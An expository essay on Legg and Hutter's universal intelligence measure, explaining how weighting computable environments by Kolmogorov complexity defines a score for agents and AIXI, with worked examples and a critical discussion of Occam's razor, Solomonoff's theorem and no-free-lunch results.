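# Rationality as high reward across many environments, weighted by Kolmogorov complexity

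## The idea, and the model of agent and environment behind it

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure of how well an agent does across every environment that a computer could simulate. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter developed it between 2005 and 2007. An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings and receives information back, such as a person, a dog, or a chess program. Each environment gives the agent reward, and the agent's score is a weighted sum of the reward it can expect in all of them. Environments that a short computer program can describe get more weight than those that need a long one. The formula also defines the ideally rational agent as the one with the highest possible score. Hutter had described that agent some years earlier under the name AIXI.

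### What expected utility leaves open

Expected-utility theory is the usual account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, according to how much it wants that outcome. For each option, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the option with the largest sum. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions behaves as if maximising such a sum.

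The lotteries also determine how far apart the outcomes are on the utility scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a ticket with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

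Most choices, unlike lotteries, don't come with known odds. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have weather statistics, but must still judge how far to trust them and whether they apply today. Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory to such cases in 1954. He showed that if an agent's preferences among possible acts satisfy six axioms, then exactly one assignment of probabilities represents the agent's beliefs, and the agent's choices maximise expected utility under those probabilities.

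But the axioms require only consistency. A mountaineer who is certain of sunshine, without any evidence, can satisfy them all and climb into a storm. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the theory as "a minimal account of rationality", one that leaves aside which beliefs are reasonable. Evidence only partly solves this problem. A consistent agent revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability it gave each hypothesis beforehand (the prior) by the probability of what actually happened under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rule doesn't supply the prior, and a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes both Bayesian statistics and Savage-style decision theory for leaving the user to choose the prior.

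Legg and Hutter propose judging an agent by the reward it earns across many environments, whatever it believes. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and summarized them as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The range of environments matters as much as the goals. They remark that Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player if the rules of chess were changed, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would have been useless until its engineers intervened.

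An agent's total now depends on how much weight each environment gets. Choosing those weights is the same problem as choosing a prior, as a small game shows.

### The interaction loop

In the Two Coins Game, which Legg and Hutter use to introduce their model, someone tosses two 50-cent coins. Before they settle, the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins, worth a dollar in total, and a wrong guess wins nothing. Then the game repeats with the same odds.

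The player is the agent, and everything else, including the coins and payouts, is the environment. In each round the agent takes an action (the guess) and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (how the coins landed) and a reward (one dollar or none). The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy, π, is a rule that maps any history to the next action, or to probabilities for the next action if the agent randomises. An environment, μ, is a rule that maps any history and the latest action to a probability for each possible next percept. The interaction starts with a percept in the 2007 paper and with an action in Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), but the order doesn't matter.

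The model doesn't describe the inner workings of the agent or the environment. It identifies an agent with its policy, so a learning algorithm and a human pushing buttons are the same agent if they would respond the same way to every history. Both the agent's policy and the environment's rule may depend on the entire history, however long, so the model doesn't make the assumption, common in engineering, that a system's present state is all one needs to know about it.

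An agent needs a goal for its intelligence to have an observable effect. Legg and Hutter supply the goal through reward, as animal trainers do. The agent always pursues reward, and the environment determines what earns it, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. A designer can therefore set a new task by specifying a new environment. If the goal were built into the agent, it could never change. Explaining the goal in words would require the agent to understand language, which would rule out even a clever dog. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, already used this arrangement.

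With two fair coins, one head is the most likely result, and a player who always guesses it wins half the rounds. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of rounds and exactly one head in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%.

| Guess | Rounds won, fair coins | Rounds won, each coin 80% heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 heads | 25% | 4% |
| 1 head | 50% | 32% |
| 2 heads | 25% | 64% |

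So the best policy for fair coins earns half the achievable reward when the coins are biased. A player who knew the bias would pick the right row. Legg constructs such an agent in his thesis. It is optimal because its designer put the true environment into it, which Legg calls "in some sense cheating". A general agent has to start with a guess, count the heads, and change the guess if the count is evidence against it.

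If these two versions of the game are the only environments, and the biased one has weight w and the fair one 1 − w, always guessing one head earns a weighted average of 0.50(1 − w) + 0.32w dollars a round. Always guessing two earns 0.25(1 − w) + 0.64w, which is more once w exceeds 25/57, or about 0.44. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser who is about to play a single round, and believes with probability w that the coins are biased, should switch from one to two at the same value of w, because the formulas for the player's expected earnings are the same.

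A weight on an environment therefore plays the same role as a prior probability. In Savage's theory, the probabilities are the agent's own and may differ between agents. Legg and Hutter instead make the weights part of the measure, so the same weights apply to every agent, even one that has no beliefs.

A policy that learns can beat both fixed guesses in the long run, since it comes to earn close to 50 cents a round from fair coins and 64 from biased ones. How soon it does so depends on the probability it first gives to the bias. Suppose the coins are biased and the player updates by Bayes' rule. A player who starts by giving the bias one chance in a million typically takes about 35 rounds to switch to guessing two heads, while one who starts at even odds guesses two heads from the first round. A player who gives the bias no chance guesses one head forever, and is still rational by Savage's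 standard.

### Which environments count

Legg and Hutter include every computable environment, a much wider range than two versions of a coin game. The term "computable" goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936.

A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. It has a finite number of internal states and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and symbol under the reading head, what to write, which way to move, and which state to enter next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example with two states. In the first, the machine writes 0, moves right and enters the second; in the second, it writes 1, moves right and returns to the first, so it writes 010101 without end. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, that for anything a step-by-step procedure can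 compute, there is a Turing machine that can compute it.

Turing also showed how to build a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine from its tape and simulates that machine step by step. One fixed device can therefore run every program, much as a laptop does. The theory needs one such device, U, as its reference machine because it measures the length of programs, which depends on the language they are written in.

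Computable means computable in principle. Turing set no limit on time or tape, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, some computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. "Every environment that a computer could simulate" therefore includes environments that no real computer will ever run.

An environment is computable if some program can take the history and the latest action and compute the probability of each possible next percept to any desired precision. A computable environment can be random, because the program only has to compute the probabilities of the outcomes. No program generates a typical infinite sequence of fair coin tosses, since the sequence has no pattern to exploit, but a very short program can compute that heads and tails each have probability one half. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time is also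 computable. The definition excludes, for example, a coin whose bias is a number with digits that no program can produce.

Legg and Hutter restrict the class to computable environments for several reasons. Without this restriction, the class would be uncountably infinite, and some environments would have no finite description, so nobody could test an agent in them by computer. Most environments would also be infinitely complex and offer an agent little structure to learn from. The computable class is still infinite, and its members can be arbitrarily complex. They can't all have the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter instead give each environment a weight of 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment, so each extra bit halves the weight.

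Some philosophers doubt that the real world belongs to the class of computable environments, for instance because they think free will requires something no program could capture. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006), an earlier and shorter version of the argument, replies that nobody has shown a physical system to lie outside the class. The longer paper adds that standard physics contains no law that is incomputable in this sense. Quantum computers can be faster than ordinary machines, but they compute nothing that an ordinary machine could not compute given time. And if physicists did find an incomputable process, computable approximations would still be extremely accurate over a huge range of situations. This last reply seems the strongest, because it does not depend on what physics turns out to be. At any moment an agent has only a finite history to go on,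 and every finite history fits some computable environment.

### Where the idea came from

The oldest part of the idea is a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. His method predicts how any sequence of symbols will continue by considering all the programs that might have produced it and giving more weight to the shorter ones. It assumes that the predictor doesn't affect what happens next. That is true of an astronomer following the planets or an investor too small to move the market, but not of a chess player, whose moves influence the opponent's replies.

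Hutter added actions, which Solomonoff's method lacked, by combining the method with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions when each affects the next. Legg dates the start of this work to the late 1990s. The result was AIXI, which Hutter described in a 2000 paper and at length in a 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

The score came last and was derived from the theory of AIXI. Legg reasoned that if AIXI is an optimally intelligent machine, the mathematics that defines it should also supply a scale for measuring every other machine. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) sketched the idea in two pages, and the full treatment followed in 2007. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt, covers the field as it has developed since.

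### A score and a standard of choice

This history left one formula with two uses that are easy to confuse. The first is as a score, which assigns a number to any policy, including that of a person or a program that presses buttons at random. Hutter prefers a graded measure to a plain definition of intelligence because agents can be more or less intelligent, and any cut-off between the intelligent and the rest would be arbitrary. The second use is as a standard of rational choice. Given an agent's past interactions with its environment, the formula picks out the action that the top-scoring agent would take next.

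Using the measure to score agents and using it as a standard of choice need different defences. A score is justified if it ranks agents sensibly. A standard of choice is a claim about how one ought to act, so its defence must give people who would weight the environments differently a reason to accept these weights. One could accept the score as a fair measure of versatility and still reject the standard. An agent with the right facts about its own world built in will do at least as well there as AIXI, but it may do very badly everywhere else. Its score is then low, yet it is odd to call it irrational for using what it knows.

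Another worry about defining rationality by results is that results can come from luck. Legg and Hutter respond with a story. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or No?" If you answer "Yes" you get the note; if you answer "No" the questioner keeps it. You try both answers a few times, and by the thirteenth note you have every reason to go on answering "Yes". But on the thirteenth note the questioner shoots anyone who answers "Yes". A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might answer "No" and survive.

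Legg and Hutter conclude that "Yes" was the intelligent answer, although "No" was the successful one. Their definition allows this because it adds up results over all environments, and the game with the gun is only one of them. A rule that rewards every "Yes" is simpler than a rule that rewards every "Yes" except the thirteenth, for which the player is shot, so the simpler rule carries more weight. The severity of being shot doesn't favour "No" either, because for every game that punishes the thirteenth "Yes" there is another, about equally simple, that punishes the thirteenth "No", and the first twelve rounds give the player no way to distinguish them.

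The verdict depends on the weights, though. If most of the weight went to games with a gun behind the thirteenth "Yes", the dim player's answer would be the rational one.

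## Kolmogorov complexity and the weight it gives each environment

Legg and Hutter take the weights from Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how much information it takes to describe something. Three people arrived at it independently in the mid-1960s. Solomonoff was working on prediction, Andrey Kolmogorov on information and Gregory Chaitin on randomness (Bédard, 2025, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*).

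### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine U print x and stop:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can loop a trillion times and print a zero each time. The number one trillion fits into 40 bits, and the loop adds little. Suppose someone instead tosses a coin a trillion times and records the results as zeros and ones. This string is just as long, but almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than one that contains the whole string, so its complexity is about a trillion bits.

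Appearances can mislead. The first trillion binary digits of π look like coin tosses, yet a short program computes them, so their complexity is low. The program may take very long to run, but K ignores running time. (Some computable versions of the theory count it.)

Counting programs proves that most strings are like the coin tosses. There are 2^n strings of n bits. There are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−11) = 2^(n−10) − 1 programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself, and fewer than one in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter. Bédard points out that even these figures are too high, because some short programs never stop, some print strings of other lengths, and some print the same string as another program.

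### Programs that mark their own end

The weights 2^-K are usable only if their total is finite, and it isn't if any string of bits can serve as a program. In that case, a program of n + c bits could print any given n-bit string, where c is the fixed length of the print instruction. Each of the 2^n strings of that length would then weigh at least 2^-(n+c), so together they would weigh at least 2^-c. The same is true of every other length, so the total would be infinite, as it was in Solomonoff's original definition.

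The remedy is to allow only programs that mark their own end. The machine reads the program one bit at a time, and those bits alone must determine when it stops reading. No program can then be the beginning of another, because the machine would stop at the end of the shorter one. Such a set of programs is called prefix-free. Telephone numbers work the same way. If 911 is a complete number, no other number can start with 911.

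The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix-free set. Matching each string with the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with it shows why their weights can't total more than 1.

| Program | Matching numbers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 110 | 3/4 to 7/8 | 1/8 |
| 111 | 7/8 to 1 | 1/8 |

A program of length l gets an interval of width 2^-l. Two intervals overlap only if one program is the beginning of the other, which can't happen in a prefix-free set. The intervals fit side by side between 0 and 1, so their widths add up to at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality, and it holds for infinite prefix-free sets too. Different strings have different shortest programs, all from one prefix-free set, so the weights 2^-K also add up to at most 1.

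The weights add up to less than 1 because some bit strings are programs that never stop or that aren't the shortest for their output. This doesn't affect comparisons between agents, since dividing all the weights by their total would change every agent's score by the same factor.

Marking the end makes a program slightly longer. A program that prints an n-bit string x by including it verbatim must also encode its length, so K(x) can be as large as n + K(n) plus a constant. For a string of a trillion bits, this adds a few dozen bits plus the constant.

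### Changing the reference machine

K depends on the choice of U, but the invariance theorem limits how much. Let V be another universal machine, and let q be a program that makes U simulate V. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then U prints x when given q followed by p. So the complexity of x on U is at most its complexity on V plus the length of q. A program that makes V simulate U gives the reverse bound. Neither simulation program depends on x, so the same limits apply to every string, however long.

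If both translators are 20 bits long, the choice of machine hardly matters when comparing the complexity of strings as long as a trillion zeros and a trillion coin tosses. But an environment's weight halves with every bit of complexity, so a change of 20 bits can multiply or divide it by 2^20, or 1,048,576. If one environment's complexity rises by 20 bits while another's falls by 20, the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of about a trillion. Twenty bits is also very short for a translator. A translator of 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of ordinary text, can change a single weight by a factor of about 10^301.

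Suppose again that the two versions of the Two Coins Game are the only environments. On one machine, the fair game takes 100 bits and the biased game takes 103. The fair game then has eight times the weight, so the biased game has a ninth of the total, well below the 0.44 at which a player should switch to guessing two heads. On another machine, the fair game still takes 100 bits but the biased game takes 90. The biased game then has 1,024 times the weight of the fair one, and the player should guess two heads. Both cases are possible when the translators between the two machines are 20 bits long.

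Legg and Hutter say the constant will be small for reasonable machines, but the theorem doesn't define "reasonable". The harm a badly chosen machine can do to AIXI is a large, separate subject.

The theorem also requires more of a machine than universality. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) shows this with a machine that accepts a program only if it is entered twice. This machine can run everything that U can, but every complexity doubles, so no constant bounds the difference. An object with a complexity of 30 bits has a weight of about a billionth on U and about a billionth of a billionth on the other machine. The proof above works only for machines that accept a translator followed by the unchanged original program, which are the machines the theory uses.

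### Why no program can compute K

The proof that K is incomputable starts from an old paradox about descriptions. The phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" seems to describe a number, but it has only nineteen syllables.

A similar argument, with bits in place of syllables and programs in place of descriptions, shows that no program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose one could. A larger program could then use it to go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity is over a million bits. Such a string exists because there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs of up to a million bits. Say the program for K and the search instructions take 10,000 bits, and writing the number one million in a form that marks its own end takes about 40 more. Then a program of roughly 10,040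 bits prints a string that, by assumption, no program of up to a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. If the program for K were longer, a larger threshold would give the same result.

Kolmogorov stated this in 1965 without a proof. According to Vitányi, the first written proof may have been the one Alexander Zvonkin and Leonid Levin published in 1970.

One can still approximate K(x) from above by running every program short enough to matter for a fixed number of steps and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x. As the number of steps increases, the estimate never rises and eventually reaches K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running. File compressors also give upper estimates, though a compressor that doesn't recognise the digits of π will enormously overestimate their complexity.

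Chaitin showed that every fixed system of axioms has a limit such that the axioms can't prove any particular string's complexity exceeds it. As an illustration, Bédard supposes that the standard axioms of set theory have a complexity of 5,000 bits. Nearly all 6,000-bit strings would then be more complex than that, but the axioms couldn't prove this about any of them.

A known program for an environment gives only a lower bound on the environment's weight. If the program is 50 bits long, the weight is at least 2^-50, and it may be much larger if there is a shorter program that nobody has found.

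### From strings to environments

An environment is a rule for producing percepts, so K doesn't apply to it directly. Legg and Hutter therefore list the environments as μ1, μ2, μ3 and so on, write each position in binary, and define an environment's complexity as the complexity of its position. Environment number one trillion has low complexity, even though it is far down the list, because its number is easy to describe. Most positions i have no such short description, and for these *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) gives K as between log i and log i + 2 log log i, with logarithms to base 2. A typical environment near position 1,000 therefore has a weight between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines the complexity of the rule itself, without a list, as the length of the shortest self-delimiting code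 for a machine that computes it.

Legg and Hutter want the list to include only environments whose probabilities for the next percept add up to 1. A computer can list all programs, but no algorithm can determine which of them meet this condition, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. For example, a program may answer correctly for a million rounds and then go into an endless loop. The usual solution is therefore to include such programs.

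The result is a slightly larger class, the semimeasures, in which the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. For example, a program might run the fair coin game but have a 1% chance in each round of entering an endless loop before it shows the coins. The probabilities of the next percepts then add up to 0.99, and the missing 0.01 is the chance that there won't be a next percept. The chance of getting through 100 rounds is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

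Missing probability can affect which policy is best. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction has a 50% chance of ending before the reward arrives. Rewards count half in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on. Always taking the safe action is therefore worth 1, while always taking the risky one is worth 2/3.

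Researchers disagree somewhat about what the missing probability means. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that it can be read as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, but they treat semimeasures mainly as a technical trick and say that nothing depends on the reading. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for equating the missing probability with a chance of death, and suggest that it could equally stand for ignorance about what comes next. If rewards are never negative, both readings give the same value, because a dead agent earns nothing more, and an agent that assumes the worst about an unknown future counts on nothing more. The choice matters for agents with other kinds of goals, because someone then has to decide how good or bad it is for a history to break off.

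The larger class also drops the requirement that a program can calculate each probability to any desired precision. Each probability need only be lower semicomputable, meaning that some program can produce estimates that never fall and that approach the true value from below, though there may be no way to tell how close they are. For example, to estimate how likely a program that tosses coins internally is to print a certain percept next, one can follow all the possible tosses in parallel and add up the probabilities of those that have led to the percept so far. The sum can only grow, but some branches may still be running, and there is no general way to know whether they will ever print anything. The weight 2^-K is lower semicomputable for the same reason, since finding a shorter program can only raise it.

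### Two ways to build the universal mixture

With a list and a weight for each entry, one can average all the environments into a single predictive model, the universal mixture ξ. For any sequence of actions, its probability for a sequence of percepts is

ξ(percepts | actions) = sum over all ν of 2^-K(ν) × ν(percepts | actions)

where ν stands for an environment on the list. If there were only the two coin games, with weights of 8/9 for the fair one and 1/9 for the biased one, the mixture would give two heads in the first round a probability of 8/9 × 0.25 + 1/9 × 0.64, or about 29%.

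The second construction feeds the universal machine the agent's actions and bits from a fair coin, and the machine prints percepts with no limit on how long it runs. The value of ξ for a sequence of percepts is the probability that the machine prints it. This construction needs no list of environments and no explicit weights. A program of l bits comes up with probability 2^-l, so short programs are favoured automatically. Bédard compares Solomonoff's version of the idea to a monkey typing at a computer instead of a typewriter. The machine is deterministic, but it can produce random environments. For example, the first few hundred bits might encode the coin game, and the machine would then use later bits as the tosses.

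The two constructions are related through the way a universal machine reads its input. The first bits form a header that identifies which machine to imitate, and the remaining bits go to that machine. If a machine's header is 12 bits long, one random input in 4,096 starts with it, so the environment that this machine produces from random bits has a weight of 1/4096 in the total. Adding up the contributions of all headers gives a weighted sum over environments, which is the first construction with header lengths in place of K.

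On the same reference machine, then, the two versions of ξ are generally different. Researchers had long known that they differ by at most a constant factor, whatever the percepts. For sequences without actions, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved the stronger result, in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, that the two constructions produce the same set of models. Every model that comes from feeding random bits to a universal machine is exactly equal to some weighted sum. Conversely, for every weighted sum whose weights are positive and lower semicomputable, one can build a universal machine that yields exactly that model by giving the machine headers of the right lengths.

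This result makes the weights 2^-K less special than they look. Hutter argued in 2005 that they are the best choice, essentially because they are at least as large as any other permissible weights, up to a constant factor. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, showed that every universal mixture can be rewritten so that its weights have this property, so the property can't be used to choose between mixtures. The coin that generates the programs doesn't have to be fair either. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time produces a program of ten heads about once in ten tries and a program of ten tails about once in ten million, so programs of the same length are no longer equally likely. Sterkenburg proved that such a coin still gives the same set of models as a fair one, because changing the machine can exactly offset changing the coin, so any case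 for preferring simple environments can't rest on the coin being fair.

For each environment on the list, all these mixtures give every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the environment gives it. This holds because the environment's own term is part of the sum and no term is negative. For ξ, the fraction is 2^-K, where K is the environment's complexity. An environment with a complexity of 20 bits has a fraction of about a millionth, which doesn't shrink as the history grows. ξ is also lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class of environments that it averages.

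### Complexity and difficulty

A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter give the example of an environment with intricate relationships between the agent's actions and its observations, which always gives full reward whatever the agent does. Its complexity is high, and an agent will probably fail to predict what it observes next, but every policy is optimal, including one that does nothing. Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex, and here the simplest solution is trivial.

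The reverse case, a simple environment in which every good policy is complex, hardly arises if running time is unlimited. A short program for an environment can be turned into a policy by adding instructions to simulate the environment, try all possible plans and follow the best one. If distant rewards count for little enough to ignore, this policy is close to optimal, and it is longer than the environment's program by only a fixed amount. For example, the rules of chess are short, and so is a program that plays perfectly by searching every line to the end. No real computer could finish this search, but K measures only the length of a program.

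The weights depend on complexity because they are meant to apply to hypotheses about the environment. An agent that has to guess which environment it is in compares possible descriptions of it, and the available reward is only one part of each description. If the weights were based on difficulty, an agent using them would be engaging in wishful thinking, because it would treat an environment as more probable merely because it was easy to do well in.

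An environment that always gives full reward adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change the agents' ranking.

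## Why weight environments by simplicity

With weights of 2^-K, an environment that takes 30 more bits to describe than another counts for about a billionth as much. Legg and Hutter give three reasons for favoring simple environments so strongly: equal weights are impossible, intelligent people prefer simple explanations, and Solomonoff proved that a predictor with these weights learns quickly.

### No even spread over an infinite list

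Equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity, so the weights must be unequal. They must also fall toward zero as the environments' programs get longer. If the weights total 1, at most a million environments can have a weight of a millionth or more, so beyond some program length every environment weighs less than a millionth.

The argument permits almost any weighting, so it does not prove that simple environments deserve more weight. A prior could give half of the total to one environment with a million-bit program, and let the other weights rise with complexity up to a billion bits before they start to fall. The weights must also eventually fall along any other ranking that has finitely many environments at each level, such as a ranking by the length of each environment's shortest description in Finnish.

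### Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the maxim that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with a typical intelligence test question, which asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone says 10, because the kth number is 2k. But these four numbers also fit the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which gives 58 next.

The polynomial is less mysterious in another form:

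2k + 2(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4)

The second term is zero for the first four values of k and 48 at k = 5. Changing the coefficient 2 in front of the brackets changes the fifth number but not the first four, so for any fifth number there is a polynomial that fits.

Both rules predicted the four numbers perfectly, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of the rules' probabilities unchanged from the prior. If the rule 2k takes 20 bits and the polynomial takes 50, 2k is about a billion times as probable as the polynomial, both before the test starts and after four numbers. If the fifth number is 58, the probability of 2k drops to zero, however simple the rule is. The polynomial can then become the more probable rule because it was in the mixture all along. For this reason Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, credits Solomonoff with combining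 Occam's razor with Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits.

The example is good evidence about what people mean by "intelligent". Test-makers mark 10 as right and 58 as wrong, and a measure of intelligence should agree with them. It is much weaker evidence about the world, because the question's writer picked a simple rule so that other people could guess it, and no one picked the rules that govern the weather for that reason.

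Occam's razor also doesn't specify how strongly to prefer simplicity. Weights of 4^-K also favour simple environments, and would make the rule 2k about a billion billion times as probable as the polynomial. Legg and Hutter call halving the weight for each extra bit of complexity the natural choice because each bit of a program has two possible values. This is a reasonable convention, but it isn't an argument that the world is more likely to be simple.

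### Solomonoff's theorem

Solomonoff published a proof in 1978 that these weights lead to good predictions, which is a stronger reason to use them than the opinions of test-makers. In the proof, a predictor receives a sequence of bits one at a time and, before each bit, gives a probability that it will be a 1. The predictor can't influence the sequence. The bits come from some computable process μ, such as a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The predictor isn't given μ, so it uses the universal mixture ξ instead.

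The proof starts from a property called dominance, which ξ has because μ is one of the processes it averages. For every finite sequence x,

ξ(x) ≥ 2^-K(μ) × μ(x)

The next step turns dominance into a statement about individual predictions. Suppose each prediction costs the predictor −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that then occurred. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, a probability of 0.8 costs about 0.32 bits and a probability of 0.1 costs about 3.3. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it, so the costs add up to −log₂ of the probability of the whole sequence. Taking logarithms in the dominance inequality then gives

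total cost for ξ ≤ total cost for μ + K(μ)

If μ has a complexity of 100 bits, someone who knew μ from the start can never get more than 100 bits ahead, no matter how many predictions are made.

The last step goes from costs to errors. Let p be the true probability that the next bit is a 1, and q the probability according to ξ. On average, predicting with q instead of p costs at least 2(p − q)²/ln 2 extra bits. The extra costs never total more than K(μ), so

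expected total of (p − q)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

For a 100-bit process, the total is at most about 35, over all time. (Hutter's version counts the error on both possible next bits, which doubles the figure.)

An error of 0.1 contributes 0.01 to this total, so on average at most about 3,500 predictions can be off by 0.1 or more. A player bets on the coin that lands heads 80% of the time, always choosing the side with the higher probability under ξ. The player bets on tails only when the probability of heads under ξ is below one half, which is an error of at least 0.3. If the coin's program has 100 bits, this happens at most about 385 times on average in an endless series of tosses.

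An even simpler argument works when the process involves no chance. Each time ξ favours the wrong bit, it gave the actual bit a probability of at most one half, so the probability it assigns to the sequence so far falls by at least half. By dominance, that probability never falls below 2^-100, so the predictor can guess wrong at most 100 times.

These are strong guarantees for a predictor that starts with no information about its subject, but they don't specify when the errors will occur. They also apply only to prediction, and comparable guarantees fail for agents whose actions change what they observe.

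But the proof uses only the fact that μ has a positive weight. If that weight is w, the bound on the total expected squared error is −½ ln w, whatever the reason for choosing w. Suppose a 1,000-bit process gets a weight of 2^-100 and a 100-bit process gets a weight of 2^-1000. The bound is then about 35 for the complex process and 347 for the simple one. So the theorem is a reason to give every computable process some weight, but not to give simple ones more, unless one already expects to meet them more often.

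Hutter tried to close this gap by arguing that weights a short program can produce are never much larger than 2^-K, so they can't give much better error bounds. This covers the perverse statistician's weights if a short program produces them, since the process they favour is then not very complex. But the comparison excludes weightings that need a long program, and Hutter admits that this is "more of a bootstrap argument", because it uses Occam's razor to choose which weightings to compare. Hutter also proved that no other predictor does at least as well as ξ in every environment and better in one. The same is true of every mixture with positive weights, so this is no reason to prefer one of them over another.

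### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems. This is a "no free lunch" theorem, and a similar one holds for prediction. For example, any rule for guessing each bit of a three-bit sequence from the earlier bits makes 1.5 mistakes on average over the eight possible sequences, because at every point half of the remaining sequences continue with a 0 and half with a 1. Bruce Edmonds used the 1997 theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible.

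Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution and they don't use one. This is correct, and a uniform distribution is also a poor starting point for learning. It can't be defined over an infinite list of environments, but it can be defined over infinite sequences of bits by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Someone with this prior who sees a million heads in a row still gives the next head a probability of one half. The prior isn't neutral, because it amounts to certainty that the past holds no information about the future.

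Still, the reply doesn't show why these particular unequal weights are right. A method's gains on some sequences are offset by its losses on others. Hutter argues that because most environments are completely random, a method can lose only a little in each of them and perform excellently in the few that have patterns. This tradeoff is good for anyone who lives in one of those few environments, but the argument was supposed to establish that we do.

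Legg and Hutter also acknowledged that some more general theorem might limit what computable agents can achieve, though they knew of none. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had proved such a result for prediction in 1963, while criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to turn inductive reasoning into a formal logic. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. So no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

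Putnam's argument produces one failure for each predictor. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, shows that failures vastly outnumber successes, without averaging over any distribution. Suppose a predictor succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, it guesses every bit correctly. The predictor and the bits before that point then determine the rest of the sequence. There are only countably many finite strings of bits, so any predictor succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many.

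Belot then relaxes the standard, so that a method may keep making mistakes forever as long as their share of all guesses shrinks to zero. Every method now succeeds on uncountably many sequences, so comparing the sizes of the sets of successes and failures no longer helps. Belot instead uses a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of bits to a sequence, and the second player tries to make the method fail. On each turn, the second player can add bits that the method guesses wrongly until mistakes make up half of all guesses, so the share of mistakes keeps returning to one half whatever the first player does. Mathematicians treat a set as negligibly small if the second player can always keep the sequence out of it, and the set of sequences on which the method succeeds is small in this sense.

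If the method is computable, a computer can play the second player's part. Belot uses this to show that even among computable sequences, those on which a given computable method succeeds are rare exceptions. Similar results hold for methods that give probabilities. No method is best, because for any method another succeeds on all the same sequences and on others too. Every method also has an "evil twin" that always guesses the opposite and succeeds only where the original fails.

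The mixture ξ avoids the result about computable methods only because it isn't computable. A program can approximate from below the probability ξ gives to a whole sequence. But predicting the next bit requires dividing one such probability by another, and the quotient of two rising estimates can rise or fall. Belot therefore finds Solomonoff's achievement less impressive than it looks. If incomputable sequences also count, ξ fails on most sequences, like every other method.

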